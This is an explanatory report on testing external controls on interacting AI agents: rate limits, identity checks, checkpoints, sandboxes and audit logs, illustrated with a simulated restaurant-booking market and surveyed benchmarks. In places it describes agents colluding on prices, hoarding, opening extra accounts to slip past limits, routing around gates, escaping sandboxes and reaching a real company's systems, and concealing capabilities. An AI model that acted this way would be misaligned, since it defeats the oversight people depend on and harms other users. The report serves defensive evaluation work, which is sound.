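# Benchmarks and Test Environments for Controls on Interacting AI Agents

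## Controls on interacting AI agents and what it means to test them

An AI agent is a large language model that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools and observes the result. Companies and individuals use agents to shop, book, negotiate and answer customers, and these agents increasingly interact with agents that work for someone else. Some safeguards for these interactions are built into each agent. Others are part of the environment where the agents interact, including identity checks, permissions, reputation scores, audits, penalties and emergency stops. Testing these external safeguards means finding out whether they prevent harm when agents go wrong, rather than how good the agents are.

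### Agents, principals and the agentic web

This report follows the definition of an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Gradient Institute for the Australian government. The definition requires a loop in which software around the model turns its outputs into actions and feeds the results back, so a chatbot that answers a prompt once does not count. The software can also pause the loop until a person approves the next step, so it is one place where a control can attach. The think tank Brookings, in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, found no consensus on how to define an agent, and some accounts treat tool use as the defining feature.

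A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether they have one principal or several. The agents can be linked by a message, a request from one program to another, or a file that both can edit, and neither needs any information about the other. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents.

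The agentic web is the part of the internet where agents of different principals search, negotiate and transact with one another. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for an internet where agents carry out tasks over long periods and websites are open to them as well as to people. In its example, a user asks for a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and an agent searches, compares the options and pays.

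Little of this exists yet in full. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and that firms tightly restricted their customer-facing agents. But consumers' own agents had begun using services built for people, and card companies had started to let agents make payments. Mastercard launched such a service in Australia in January 2026.

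### How acceptable agents add up to a bad result

Suppose a small town has 20 restaurants with five free tables each on a Friday night, and 100 households want to eat out, so there is exactly one table per household. Every household has a booking agent, and cancelling is free. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an automated assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. If all the agents do that, the first five to get through take all 100 tables, and the other 95 find the town full. By the evening, the five have kept one table each and cancelled the other 95 bookings, perhaps too late for anyone else to use them.

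None of the five agents broke a rule or told a lie, and each did what its principal asked. Making them more obedient would not help, because the problem is that the 100 principals have diverging interests. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict between users. Restraint by a single household doesn't help either, because an agent that books one table loses out to an agent that books 20. Reid and colleagues argue the same about shared resources of any kind, and conclude that the limit has to come from the shared framework in which the agents operate. Such a limit is a system-level control, which is a rule or mechanism outside the individual agents that limits, monitors, prices or penalises what they do together. In the town, it could be as simple as a limit of one live booking per household per evening.

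Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents' goals coincide and whether their cooperation is desirable, and arrive at three types.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. For example, two agents working for one household, both told to arrange dinner, might book different restaurants. Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination by training one model on US driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were old (GPT-3.5) and the sample was small, but the cause is fairly clear, since each model had learned a workable convention that was incompatible with the other's.

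Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome in such a setting where some alternative would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The Friday night example fits this definition, since the five lucky households could have eaten at the same five tables while the other 95 ate too.

Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, usually at the expense of a third party. Suppose the restaurants use agents to set booking fees. Each agent's records show that rivals match every cut, so each agent stops cutting, and fees drift upwards without a single message passing between them. Something like this appears to have happened with much simpler software. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and the 2020 study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that margins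 rose by 28% where two stations competed. (Reid and colleagues, citing the 2024 version, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three sellers.)

Hammond and colleagues expect better models to prevent much miscoordination, because communication and reasoning about others improve with general ability. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the desired outcome and greater capability may make things worse. If they are right, a control against hoarding or price-fixing that worked on last year's agents needs to be tested again on this year's.

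### Kinds of control

The six types of control below differ in how they act on the agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for supervised markets in which agents trade with one another, describes versions of all six. These are designs without test results.

| Type of control | How it acts | In the restaurant town |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and identity | Lets in only agents with a known principal | Each agent carries a credential tied to one household |
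| Permissions on actions | Fixes what an agent may do | An agent may hold one table per evening |
| Reputation | Shows others an agent's past conduct | Restaurants can see how often an agent cancels |
| Audits and penalties | Checks the records and makes breaches costly | A hoarding agent forfeits a deposit |
| Limits on speed | Caps how fast an agent can act | An agent may send one booking request a minute |
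| Emergency stops | Halts one agent or the whole market | The booking system freezes when cancellations spike |

The types depend on one another. A limit of one table per household fails if one agent can register as 20 households, which is called a Sybil attack. Reputation has the same weakness, because an agent with a bad record can return under a new name or create false identities to praise it. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Reid and colleagues therefore class identity systems and shared logs as "foundational" controls that the others depend on. They divide most of the others into controls that prevent a failure and controls that limit the damage once it is under way.

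Every control also has drawbacks. A speed limit slows down the honest diner. Human approval of each large purchase removes much of the speed that made the agent worth using. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility that rigorous safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than reckless ones, so that customers choose the reckless ones unless they can see the difference.

Many of these controls have long histories in human institutions, but a control's record with people is weak evidence that it will work on agents. Reid and colleagues think that some will work, such as narrow permissions, audit trails and the separation of duties. They think others rest on facts about people that are not true of agents. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, a thousand copies of one agent share the same flaw, and a failure can spread faster than a person can step in. A summary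 by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), also called *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, makes the milder claim that none of the failures is entirely new, but that with agents they come faster, at greater scale and with fewer chances for a person to catch them.

### Who can apply a control

Someone must have the power to impose the booking limit. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

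Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. A restaurant group might have one agent for bookings, another for staffing and another for buying food. The group can apply any control in the table on its own authority.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. A booking platform is an example if both the restaurants and the diners' agents accept its terms. Each organisation still controls its own agents, but the platform controls what passes between them, or the participants do so jointly if they made the rules by mutual agreement. The platform can require credentials, enforce the one-table limit and suspend an agent that breaks it, which no single diner or restaurant can do.

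Open environments have no common authority. The diner's agent goes straight to each restaurant's website. Each side can still apply its own controls. The household can give its agent few tools and a spending cap, and the restaurant can treat every visitor as untrusted. But a limit across all 20 restaurants would require both a common standard, adopted voluntarily, and public infrastructure for verifying identities. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They also know of no deployed reputation system that resists both false identities and inflated praise.

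An organisation can misjudge its own tier. For example, a company that builds a service agent for human customers may believe that it governs the whole system, but that is no longer true once a customer sends an agent instead.

### Testing the agent and testing the control

Someone who reports that a booking agent "passed its test" could mean different things. One is that the agent can do the task. To test this capability, the tester repeatedly asks the agent for a table for four at seven o'clock and counts how often it gets one.

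A tester can also check whether the agent behaves well by giving it the chance to hoard tables and watching whether it does. Reid and colleagues use "propensity" for what an agent tends to do under the conditions of deployment, as opposed to what it is able to do. Propensity can change with the other agents around it, so an agent that books one table in a quiet town may book 20 in a crowded one.

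A test of a system-level control checks whether the control holds when an agent behaves badly. The tester makes sure that some agents hoard, instructing them to if necessary, and has one of them register under several names. The tester then runs the evening with the booking limit off and again with it on, counting how many households eat each time. The tester also counts false alarms, which are permitted bookings that the limit wrongly refuses. Reid and colleagues classify such testing as "assurance", which concerns the reliability of the controls and only indirectly that of the agents.

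An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. If every agent in the test books only one table, the limit has nothing to stop, so the absence of hoarding is no evidence that it works. An agent may also fail to hoard only because it cannot use the booking form, and the result is then wrongly credited to the limit. A control can still be needed when each agent behaves acceptably, as every agent did on the Friday night. A test therefore needs both agents that break the rules and large groups of agents that follow them.

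Controls are needed partly because it is hard to show that the agents themselves are safe. As Reid and colleagues explain, a single example proves that an agent can do something, but proving that it cannot would take exhaustive testing, and the agent may conceal what it can do. An organisation also usually cannot inspect agents that belong to others. Tests of controls therefore tend to assume from the start that the agents are unsafe. In containment testing, for example, human testers take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of the limits placed on the agent. To test human oversight, testers insert outputs they know to be wrong among the requests for approval and measure how many the reviewers catch.

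### Test environments and benchmarks

A test environment, or testbed, is a bounded world with agents, tools, rules and records in which a tester can switch a control on and off. The restaurant town would become one if it were written as software, with 20 booking sites, 100 agents and a log of every request, though a useful test has further requirements. A benchmark is a test environment with fixed tasks, procedure and scoring, so that teams testing different booking limits can compare results. A fixed benchmark becomes outdated as real agents and marketplaces keep changing.

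A benchmark is deployable if others can run it on the agents and controls they use, without rebuilding them for the test. For example, a platform should be able to plug in its own identity check, because a simplified copy might not have the same flaws. The Singapore AI Safety Institute makes a similar point about models in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*. It warns that a model with a high leaderboard score may still fail when it is deployed with a company's own data and guardrails and used in longer exchanges.

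Building a deployable benchmark is mostly an engineering problem when one organisation runs all the agents. It is harder when the agents belong to several organisations, because no one has access to all of them. Either the organisations bring their agents into a shared test environment, or the tester builds stand-ins for the missing ones. Reid and colleagues consider tests with stand-ins weaker evidence, because the results depend on the tester's guesses about how others built their agents.

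## The parts of a test environment and how a test is run

A small version of the restaurant town shows the parts of a test environment. It has 20 buyer agents, each working for one household, and five seller agents, each taking bookings for a restaurant with four tables, so there is one table per household. The control is a limit on how many booking requests each buyer agent may send in an evening. To find out whether the limit helps, a tester needs a simulated world, a population of agents, some agents that misbehave, a point where the limit attaches, a complete record of events, a separate account of what really happened (the ground truth) and a scorer.

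### What each part does and how it breaks

The simulated world is ordinary software. It stores the state of the market (who holds which table) and gives the agents tools for changing it, such as a booking form and a cancel button. From the starting state, the rules and the agents' actions, it computes a new state and a reply to each agent. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a simple way to run such a world. Each agent runs in an isolated session, and a central coordinator requests an action from every agent, waits for them all, then computes the result and sends out the feedback. The isolation stops agents from reading each other's instructions or reasoning, which real competitors couldn't do. But waiting for every agent removes the race between them, which is part of the problem in a booking market. A test of a speed limit needs a simulated world with a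 clock, where the faster agent gets the table.

A simulated world can also be flawed because it leaves something out. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, criticises fixed benchmarks for often omitting detailed permission boundaries and actions with irreversible effects. If the simulated restaurants could refill a cancelled table instantly, however late the cancellation, hoarding would deprive nobody of a dinner, and the test could not show any benefit from limiting it.

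The population consists of models with instructions, memory and tools, and it produces a stream of requests and messages. Running 20 copies of the same model with the same prompt is easy, but copies tend to make the same choice at the same moment, and real households would probably not all use the same agent. A less visible problem is that the software sometimes cannot read an agent's answer. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026), where agents repeatedly pick one of two sides and the less crowded side wins, an agent whose answer is unreadable "plays a fair coin that round". The test needs some rule of this kind, but each coin toss adds random behaviour that looks like a decision, so the tester has to report how often it happened.

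Hostile agents need a goal, a budget and some knowledge of the control. If they are too weak or too ignorant, almost any control will look good. A buyer agent that knows only that it should book everywhere will hit the request limit and stop, but one that knows the limit applies to each agent separately may open a second account. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, therefore want testers to state what attackers know, what they can reach, how much they can spend and whether they adapt to the defence. The test should also include agents that are faulty but not hostile, such as one that resends its request whenever a reply is slow.

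The control sits at a point that actions pass through. In the booking market, this is a gate between the buyers' booking form and the sellers, and it passes on or refuses each request. The gate fails if buyers can get around it. If they can also ask sellers for tables by chat message, and the gate counts only booking forms, its records will show perfect compliance while the hoarding continues. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, points out that blocking one step of an attack proves little while another route stays open. It also distinguishes stopping an attack from repairing the damage. In the booking market, refusing a hoarder's next request does not release the tables it already holds.

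The record includes every message, tool call, reply, change of state and decision by the gate, with times and identities, and should let someone else reconstruct the run. Of the 44 security evaluations that *SoK* reviews, 20 kept full traces, another 20 kept the agents' messages or actions, and four kept only outcomes. Even a full trace can leave the cause unclear. It may show that one agent received a false message and that another later booked five tables, without showing that the first event led to the second. Only one of the 20 evaluations with full traces also recorded which events depended on which. Recorded dependencies still don't prove the cause, so *SoK* recommends replaying the run with the suspected cause removed. To make a replay possible, the record must also cover the set-up, for which Baek and colleagues list model versions and settings, prompts, tool versions, permissions,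 the initial contents of memory and of the environment, and how the agents are linked.

The ground truth is the actual allocation of tables, plus a list of which household owns each agent and a list of which agents the tester told to hoard. Neither the agents nor the gate can see these lists. The ground truth is worthless if the tester derives it from the control's own records, because a gate that failed to detect one household using three accounts will have recorded them as three households that followed the rules.

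The ground truth must also record the right kind of event. Baek and colleagues separate three things that researchers have all counted as successful attacks: a change in the model's answer, a change in what the agent plans or does, and a verifiable harmful change in the system. For example, a buyer agent under a rival's influence might write that it will book everywhere, then send five requests, and then hold five tables. Another household loses its dinner only if the agent actually holds the tables.

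The scorer compares the record with the ground truth and returns numbers. The usual problem is that it's unclear what those numbers count. The most common measure in the security literature is the attack success rate, which 13 of the 44 evaluations in *SoK* compute, but different studies count different events as a success. Suppose four hoarders each try to book all five restaurants, and the gate lets each of them through twice. The success rate is 40% if the unit is an attempt, since eight of the 20 succeeded, but 100% if the unit is a hoarder, since all four ended up with more tables than they needed.

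### One test from start to finish

Before the first run, the tester sets the agents' instructions, the request limit and the measures. The tester instructs four of the 20 buyer agents to book a table at every restaurant and cancel late, and the other 16 to book one table anywhere. An agent can find out whether a restaurant is full only by sending it a request, and the four hoarders act quickly, so their requests arrive first. The limit is two requests per agent per evening. The main measure is the number of households that eat. A refusal by the gate counts as a false alarm if the household has no table yet, because that household is entitled to keep looking.

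The test has three arms. In the first, there is no rule. In the second, each agent's instructions include a limit of two requests, but nothing checks whether the agent complies. In the third, the instructions are the same, but the gate refuses every request after the second. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses this design in a simulated market where two firms decide how much of two products to sell. Its arms are an ungoverned market, a market with a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, and a market with outside enforcement.

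The test includes a written-rule arm because announcing a rule can be enough to make it work. A tester who compared only the first and third arms couldn't tell whether some or all of the improvement came from the written rule, in which case the gate might be unnecessary. The third arm has to keep the written rule so that the gate is the only difference between it and the second arm.

All three arms start with the same tables, household preferences, hoarders and random seed (the number from which the software generates its chance events). The models may still behave differently from one batch to the next. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared its conditions on 12 matched seeds. Given the same input, a model chose a particular service 41.0% of the time in one batch and 58.3% and 59.0% in two others. A tester who ran the first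 arm on Monday and the third on Friday could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of the limit. It is safer to alternate the arms within one batch and repeat the whole set many times.

The possible outcomes follow from the set-up by arithmetic, before any model has run.

| Arm | Tables the hoarders hold | Tables left for the other 16 | Households that eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 0 | 4 |
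| Written rule, two of the four hoarders obey | 14 | 6 | up to 10 |
| Enforced rule, ordinary buyers spread out | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Enforced rule, all buyers start at the top of the list | 8 | 12 | 4 |

With no rule, each of the four hoarders books one table at each of the five restaurants, so together they take all 20 tables in town. They use four and cancel the other 16 too late. Under the written rule, each hoarder that disobeys takes three more tables than the rule allows, so the result depends on how many obey. Enforcing the rule limits the hoarders to eight tables in total and leaves 12 for everyone else.

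In the last row, all the agents are copies of one model and try the restaurants in the order the directory lists them. The hoarders fill the first two restaurants. The 16 ordinary buyers then each spend both their requests on those two, while 12 tables stay free elsewhere. Four households eat, the same number as with no rule, even though the gate let nobody exceed the limit. The rule fails because the gate counts requests, while the harm comes from holding tables. A limit of one live booking per household would have let all 20 households eat.

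The number of false alarms might not show this. If the 16 buyers try a third time, the gate refuses them and the scorer records 16 false alarms. If they have read the rule and give up after two attempts, the scorer records none, though just as many people are left without a table. So the tester has to count unbooked tables as well as refused requests.

The tester next attacks the limit by letting one hoarder open two more accounts. This gives it six requests, enough to take a table at all five restaurants. The hoarders now hold 11 tables, and at most 13 households eat. The gate's log shows no breach, since no account sent more than two requests. The tester can trace the missing dinners to a weak identity check only by using the hidden list of account owners.

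Testers also need to vary scarcity, because a control that helps at one level may not help at another. If each restaurant had eight tables, the hoarders could take their 20 and still leave 20 for the other 16 households, so the limit could not help and might do harm. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a simulated fishery and may make their own rules, with penalties for excessive catches. Self-government raised the survival rate of the full community by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the catch alone could not support all five.

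### Keeping the test contained

The sellers in the test are simulated and the tables are entries in a database, because real restaurants would lose 16 bookings in an evening in the no-rule arm.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a set of linked markets where agents trade a "sandbox economy". They describe its boundary by its permeability, the extent to which events inside the sandbox and events outside can affect each other. They worry about contagion across a highly permeable boundary, which they compare to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden market collapse. They think a completely impermeable economy would be useless, because agents eventually have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. But they see more value in sealing the sandbox for testing, and suggest that higher-risk sectors may require agents to go through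 an impermeable one first.

Nothing should get out of a test environment, but the tester can let some things in. Recorded prices, real menus or the pattern of cancellations on an actual booking platform make the simulated evening more like a real one. The tester can also seal the boundary without anyone else's cooperation. Nobody can do this for the wider agent economy, where, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, permeability depends on the choices of many separate actors.

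Sealing a test environment starts with where the model runs. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built for its own evaluations, the model and the software directing it stay outside the isolated machine. When the model requests a command, that software sends it to the machine and returns the result. The machine therefore doesn't need a connection to the model's provider, a connection that would weaken its isolation. The institute describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, whether it can break out into the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. A buyer agent in the reservation market needs a booking form, a cancel button and a message box, but does not need to run its own code or connect to the internet.

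*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agent platforms, recommends similar measures for live systems. File and network access should be off unless someone has granted it, a separate layer should handle passwords so that the tools never have access to them, and the system should have resource quotas and a kill switch. A test can go further and contain no real credentials. The buyers' payment cards then work only at a simulated bank, so an agent that steals one can't spend real money.

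The tester must also check that the isolation works. Before the run, someone tries from inside the sandbox to contact an outside address, read a file on the host and pay with a test card at a real shop. Each attempt should fail and be logged as a failure. UK AISI runs evaluations of whether agents can escape from sandboxes, and it is considering what to do about agents that attack the controlling software from inside. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reported that agents under evaluation reached the systems of a real outside company in July 2026. Newer models may escape a sandbox that contained older ones, so the tester needs to repeat these checks with every new model.

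### Five requirements that pull against each other

In June 2026, four organisations offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent AI safety, including work on better test environments. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) names the other three as Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), the Cooperative AI Foundation (which funds research on cooperation among AI systems) and ARIA (a British government agency for ambitious research). Google's charitable arm also supports the fund. The full call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists testbeds first among its four research areas, on the grounds that progress in the other three is hard to evaluate or compare without them. It sets five requirements.

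A testbed should be scalable, with a realistic number of agents and variety of tools. It should be high-fidelity, with agents that behave like those built on frontier models (the most capable current models) rather than a rough abstraction of them. It should be externally valid, which the call defines modestly as having a principled account of when people should and should not trust the results. It should also be safe, so that researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it, and reproducible, so that they can compare methods.

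The reservation market does well on safety and fairly well on reproducibility. It is weak on scale, and its fidelity depends on which models the tester can afford. If each of the 25 agents makes 30 calls to a model in an evening, one run takes 750 calls, and three arms with 12 repeats each take 27,000. That is manageable even with an expensive model. The same experiment with 10,000 agents would take 10.8 million calls. Some failures may appear only in large populations, so the tester has to choose between running many agents on a cheap model and running a few on a better one.

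The other requirements also conflict. Frontier models usually run on their makers' servers, and the makers can change or withdraw them, so the most realistic test may be impossible to repeat a year later. Researchers can keep an unchanged copy of a model with downloadable weights, but it may lag behind the agents that people actually use. Isolating the test environment from real systems makes the test safer but reduces its external validity.

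To address the conflict between scale and fidelity, Schmidt Sciences and its partners suggest using distilled models as stand-ins, which are small models trained to imitate the outputs of large ones. A distilled buyer agent might book, cancel and haggle much as the original does but cost much less to run.

Whether it would do so in a crowd is uncertain. A stand-in can match the large model's average behaviour and still differ in how strongly its copies act alike, which in the reservation market determined whether there were 16 dinners or four. The set-up of *Crowded at the Frontier* could be used to check this. It mixes agents running a frontier model with agents running a smaller model of the same family, gives them all the same prompt, does not tell them which model the others use, and varies the proportion. If the small model were a faithful substitute, changing the proportion should not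 change how the crowd behaves. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, which is some reason to expect a difference in markets.

Using small models for the hostile agents is the larger risk. A small model may never try opening a second account, so a control tested only against small models will look stronger than it is. A reasonable compromise is to use cheap models for the ordinary households and frontier models for the hoarders, then repeat a few runs with frontier models throughout. If the results differ, those from the cheaper setup are not safe to rely on.

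The call does not specify which controls to test, but the interventions it proposes for study include limits on how fast agents may act and circuit breakers for unstable networks, so something like the booking limit would fit. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, projects can run for one to two years and request up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn. No list of awardees had appeared by early December, and environments built with this money are unlikely to produce results before 2027.

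### What existing benchmarks leave out

Chen and colleagues checked how far existing security benchmarks measure the platform around an agent, rather than the success of attacks on the agent. They defined eight measures that a platform ready for real use should do well on, and looked for them in ten benchmarks. Six of the eight measures were not covered by any of the benchmarks.

| Measure | What it would tell a tester | Benchmarks that cover it, out of 10 |
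|---|---|---|
| Capability overreach rate | How often agents go beyond their declared permissions | 0 |
| Mean time to recovery | How long the system takes to recover from an attack | 0 |
| Provenance completeness | Whether each action and stored memory has a verifiable source | 0 |
| Plan mutation coverage | Whether an agent that changes its plan needs fresh approval | 0 |
| Operational audit breadth | Whether the logs hold everything an auditor needs | 0 |
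| Revocation time to containment | How quickly withdrawing a permission takes effect | 0 |
| Memory cross-session persistence | Whether a planted memory survives into later sessions | 1, in part |
| Agent efficiency under safeguards | How much useful work agents still do with safeguards on | 3, in part |

The sample is small, its coding rests on one analyst's judgement, and the search ended in March 2026. Many of the ten benchmarks were designed to test whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack a single agent, not to measure recovery or audits. Still, a buyer of system-level controls would ask about these properties. Chen and colleagues also argue that more effort alone will not close some of the gaps. A tester cannot measure how often agents exceed their permissions until there is a standard way to write the permissions down, and a benchmark that ends after one session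 cannot show what happens in the next.

Other surveys find that few benchmarks deal with interacting agents and most attack studies do not test a defence. Of the work that Baek and colleagues examined, ten of the 11 security benchmarks involve single agents, and seven of the 22 attack studies evaluate a defence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that nine of 40 benchmarks deal mainly with multi-agent risks. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for failures that spread from agent to agent in real deployments.

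The 44 evaluations in *SoK* all concern multi-agent systems, so they are the closest to what a tester of system-level controls needs. Sixteen of them test a defence as well as an attack or failure. In 42, membership is fixed from the start, and in the other two a single administrator can add agents during the run. Fixed membership rules out some of the most important tests of identity and reputation, such as those in which an agent leaves and returns under a new name.

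*SoK* also finds that most of the evaluations cannot show what interaction contributed to the failure. Twenty-one of them study failures that could also happen to an agent working alone, but only six ran the single-agent version for comparison. In the reservation market, the comparison run would have one buyer and five sellers. If that buyer also fails to get a table, the fault is probably in the agent or the booking form, and limiting the other agents will not fix it.

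*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) found no benchmark that measures whether agents' goals drift during sustained operation, and no framework for testing whether agents comply with the rules of different jurisdictions. Researchers have paid far more attention to controls that act when an agent tries to use a tool. Of the 12 defence systems that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 check or restrict tool use at that point, only two offer even partial help with recovery afterwards, and none protects the agent's stored memory.

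## Testing the checks that allow or block an agent's actions

The simplest system-level control is a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its effect. For example, when an agent asks to cancel a flight, a separate program checks the request against the rules before it reaches the airline's database, and either passes it on or refuses it. The checkpoint works the same way whether the agent is careless, hijacked or mistaken. It is also fairly easy to test, because each action is either permitted or not.

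### Replay, injection and live runs

A tester can replay recorded actions by sending old requests to the checkpoint as though agents were making them now. This takes few resources and gives every checkpoint being compared exactly the same input. But replay does not show how an agent would react to a refusal, such as by trying again, looking for another route or giving up.

A tester can also inject known violations into a stream of ordinary actions. This provides ground truth without separate labeling, because the tester knows which actions were planted. However, the method tests the checkpoint only against violations that somebody thought of.

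The third way is to run agents live on the same tasks, with the checkpoint off and then on. Only a live run shows whether the agents still get their work done with the checkpoint on, but it is the most expensive of the three, and the results vary from run to run.

### The measures and the base rate

Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions and 1% of them are violations. A checkpoint catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the permitted actions.

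| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations prevented | violations blocked ÷ all violations | 95 ÷ 100 = 95% |
| Share that escape | violations let through ÷ all violations | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| False alarm rate | permitted actions blocked ÷ all permitted actions | 198 ÷ 9,900 = 2% |
| Precision | violations blocked ÷ all actions blocked | 95 ÷ 293 = 32% |
| Delay | time of the verdict or the block − time of the request | depends on the system |

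So about two in three blocks stop a permitted action. The checkpoint is fairly accurate, but there are 99 permitted actions for every violation, and blocking 2% of them produces about two wrong blocks for every violation. If 10% of the actions were violations, the same checkpoint would have a precision of 84%, and if half were, 98%. Many test sets contain a large share of violations, so the precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in deployment.

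Some recent work corrects for this. *StepShield* (2026) computes precision for a test set in which 8.1% of the cases are violations. A language model judge catches 95.4% of the violations and flags 5.6% of the harmless cases, so its precision is about 60%. At a violation rate of 1%, its precision would drop to about 15%. A cruder pattern-matching guard catches 86% of the violations but flags 78% of the harmless cases, so 91% of its alerts are false. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which assumes a violation rate of 8%, found no model that combined good precision with few misses.

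The false alarm rate also depends on whether the tester counts actions or whole runs. With a 2% rate per action, a run of 15 permitted actions has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) counts by run. In a set of 114 multi-agent recordings, its trained guard missed 18.75% of the violating runs and wrongly blocked something in 66.67% of the others. The recordings average 15 calls each, so under the same assumption, a false alarm rate of about 7% per call would be enough to produce the 66.67% figure. The percentages imply that only 18 runs had no violation, so the estimate of the false alarm rate is rough.

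Delay matters less if the checkpoint holds the action until the check is complete, because the wait then slows the agent without making it less safe. If the action goes ahead in the meantime, a slow check can only detect damage after it has happened.

### Planted violations and labelled recordings

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, April 2026) tests a system that reads the log entries agents produce as they work (telemetry), compares them with 25 written policies, and applies graded responses, from an alert to cutting the agent off. The test used five agents that process orders for an online shop and handle the personal data of EU citizens. In each of ten runs, Pathak and Jain planted 25 violations, such as sending the data to a server in the United States, among 500 operations.

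The system prevented 98.3% of the violations, compared with 78.8% for a guard that checks each agent separately and 27.1% for a dashboard with no automatic enforcement. It wrongly acted on 0.9% of the legitimate operations. Its median delay was 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to enforce a response. The grades seem to reduce false alarms a good deal. When Pathak and Jain allowed only "allow" and "deny", the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because borderline cases became outright refusals.

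The headline figure comes from only 250 planted violations, of which about four escaped. Pathak and Jain also report 99.7% prevention on 12,000 traces with no planted violations, and they consider this number more realistic. But the roughly 37 escapes they describe are 0.3% of all the traces, and the prevention rate should be calculated from the number of violations instead. If 5% of the traces had contained a violation, 37 of 600 violations would have escaped, a prevention rate of about 94%.

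Both delays start when the log entry for a step closes, which is normally when the step ends. But a violation counts as prevented only if the block comes before the operation is complete. A block issued after a step ends can still prevent a violation that takes several steps, by stopping the next step, but it comes too late for a single payment or email.

In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recordings and labelled each run by hand. Their system translates the written instructions that come with an agent's tools into logical conditions, then checks everything the agent has done so far against them. This is useful when the violation is a missing step. For example, if an agent skips a required validation of an intermediate file before using it, every call it makes still looks normal on its own.

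The test set contains 72 runs with a violation and 80 without. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec and Progent, two earlier systems that judge each action as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that reads the whole recording. The figures in the last column below hold only if the error rates stay the same when violations are rarer.

| System | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Clean runs flagged, of 80 | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% of runs were violations |
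|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 90% | 9% |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 | 91% | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 74% | 3% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 46% | 1% |

The judge ranks slightly ahead on precision alone, although it misses a third of the violations. Li and colleagues therefore also use a balanced error, ½ × (share of violations missed + false alarm rate), which can't be improved simply by blocking more or blocking less. On these runs, it is about 7% for VIGIL and 52% for Progent, making Progent no better than random guessing. However, the formula gives missed violations and false alarms equal weight, which few organisations would do for large payments.

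VIGIL missed a violation that took place inside a script because the record showed no separate tool calls. It also raised a false alarm over a single calendar change because the translation of a rule about bulk changes into logic had lost the word "bulk". A language model does this translation, which takes up most of the average delay of 4.38 seconds. The logical check takes 0.27 seconds. Another design avoids the translation by having a small trained model judge written rules directly. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), this design produced separate verdicts on 1,000 rules in 1.81 seconds.

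Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs with tools that companies and open-source projects had released. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of them. That precision is encouraging, but we can't tell from the confirmed alerts how many violations VIGIL missed.

### Blocking an action because the facts have changed

An action can be permitted when an agent decides on it and forbidden a second later. In the restaurant town, an agent might see that a table is free and ask its household for approval. While it waits, the restaurant might correct its opening hours or give the table to someone else. Either event changes the restaurant's record, but only giving the table away makes the booking wrong.

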